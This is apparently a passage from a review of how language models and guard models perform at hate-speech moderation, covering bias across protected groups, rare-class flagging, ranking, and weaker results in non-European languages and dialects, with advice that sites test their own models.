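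Wang and Song also tried adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4 Preview's extra miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, and DeepSeek Flash's fell from 4.4 to 2.6. Both drops could be due to chance. But the definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview's extra miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. It let through 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before, with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A site that adds a list of protected groups to its policy therefore needs to test the groups it left out as well as those it named.

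All four models that Wang and Song tested came from Chinese developers, and they did not test the leading American models. In *Lost in Moderation*, the 2025 audit of commercial services, OpenAI's service seemed the least biased when the researchers swapped identity terms. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that smaller and regional models often treated groups more unequally than the most advanced models did. A site that chooses a small model to save money should test that model rather than rely on results for larger models in the same family.

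### Ordinary posts, other languages and dialects

A model that does well on a test set can still wrongly flag many posts on a real platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful, and GPT-5.1 could catch a large share of them only by flagging far more tweets that were not hateful.

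Much of this happens because hateful tweets are rare. If a model caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, only about 12% of its flags would be right. Many of the mistakes Tonneau and colleagues examined in older classifiers, including Perspective, were tweets that swore or insulted somebody without attacking a protected group. Those flags might be correct for a site whose policy is to remove all toxic comments.

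The older classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so moderators could find that half by starting at the top. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers in this test, and those can't put a queue in order. A site that wants a language model to rank comments has to get a score from it and test the ranking for each group.

Performance was particularly poor outside European languages. In a simulation of moderators working through the highest-scoring tweets, Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to prevent a similar share of people's exposure to hate. The difference came partly from the number of tweets and partly from weaker detection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a similar pattern in AfriHate, a 2025 collection in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers, on which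 models' results depended heavily on the language.

Guard models have the same weakness. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the harmful requests in one multilingual test set and 29% in another. About 95% of its flags were correct in both sets, and it raised few false alarms largely because it flagged few requests.

Developers have begun to fill this gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for ten Indian languages and English that wrongly flagged none of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. This is encouraging, but those are requests to a chatbot, and a site would still have to test harmless posts about castes and religions in each language. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides HateCheck-style functional tests for Southeast Asian languages with few existing resources. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a guard model with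 separate results for each language, for custom policies and for false positives on harmless text, which are a starting point for buyers.

There is less evidence on dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of a speaker's ethnicity to texts, either by stating it or by using features of a dialect, and found that this changed whether four language models judged some of the texts hateful. How often the verdicts changed depended on the model and the ethnicity. The 2026 test of 19 models as raters, in which 18 rated African American English as more toxic, suggests that the problem persists, but it did not give the models a moderation policy to apply. A site with many users who write in a dialect will have to run its own test with a policy, using harmless posts that speakers of the dialect have checked.
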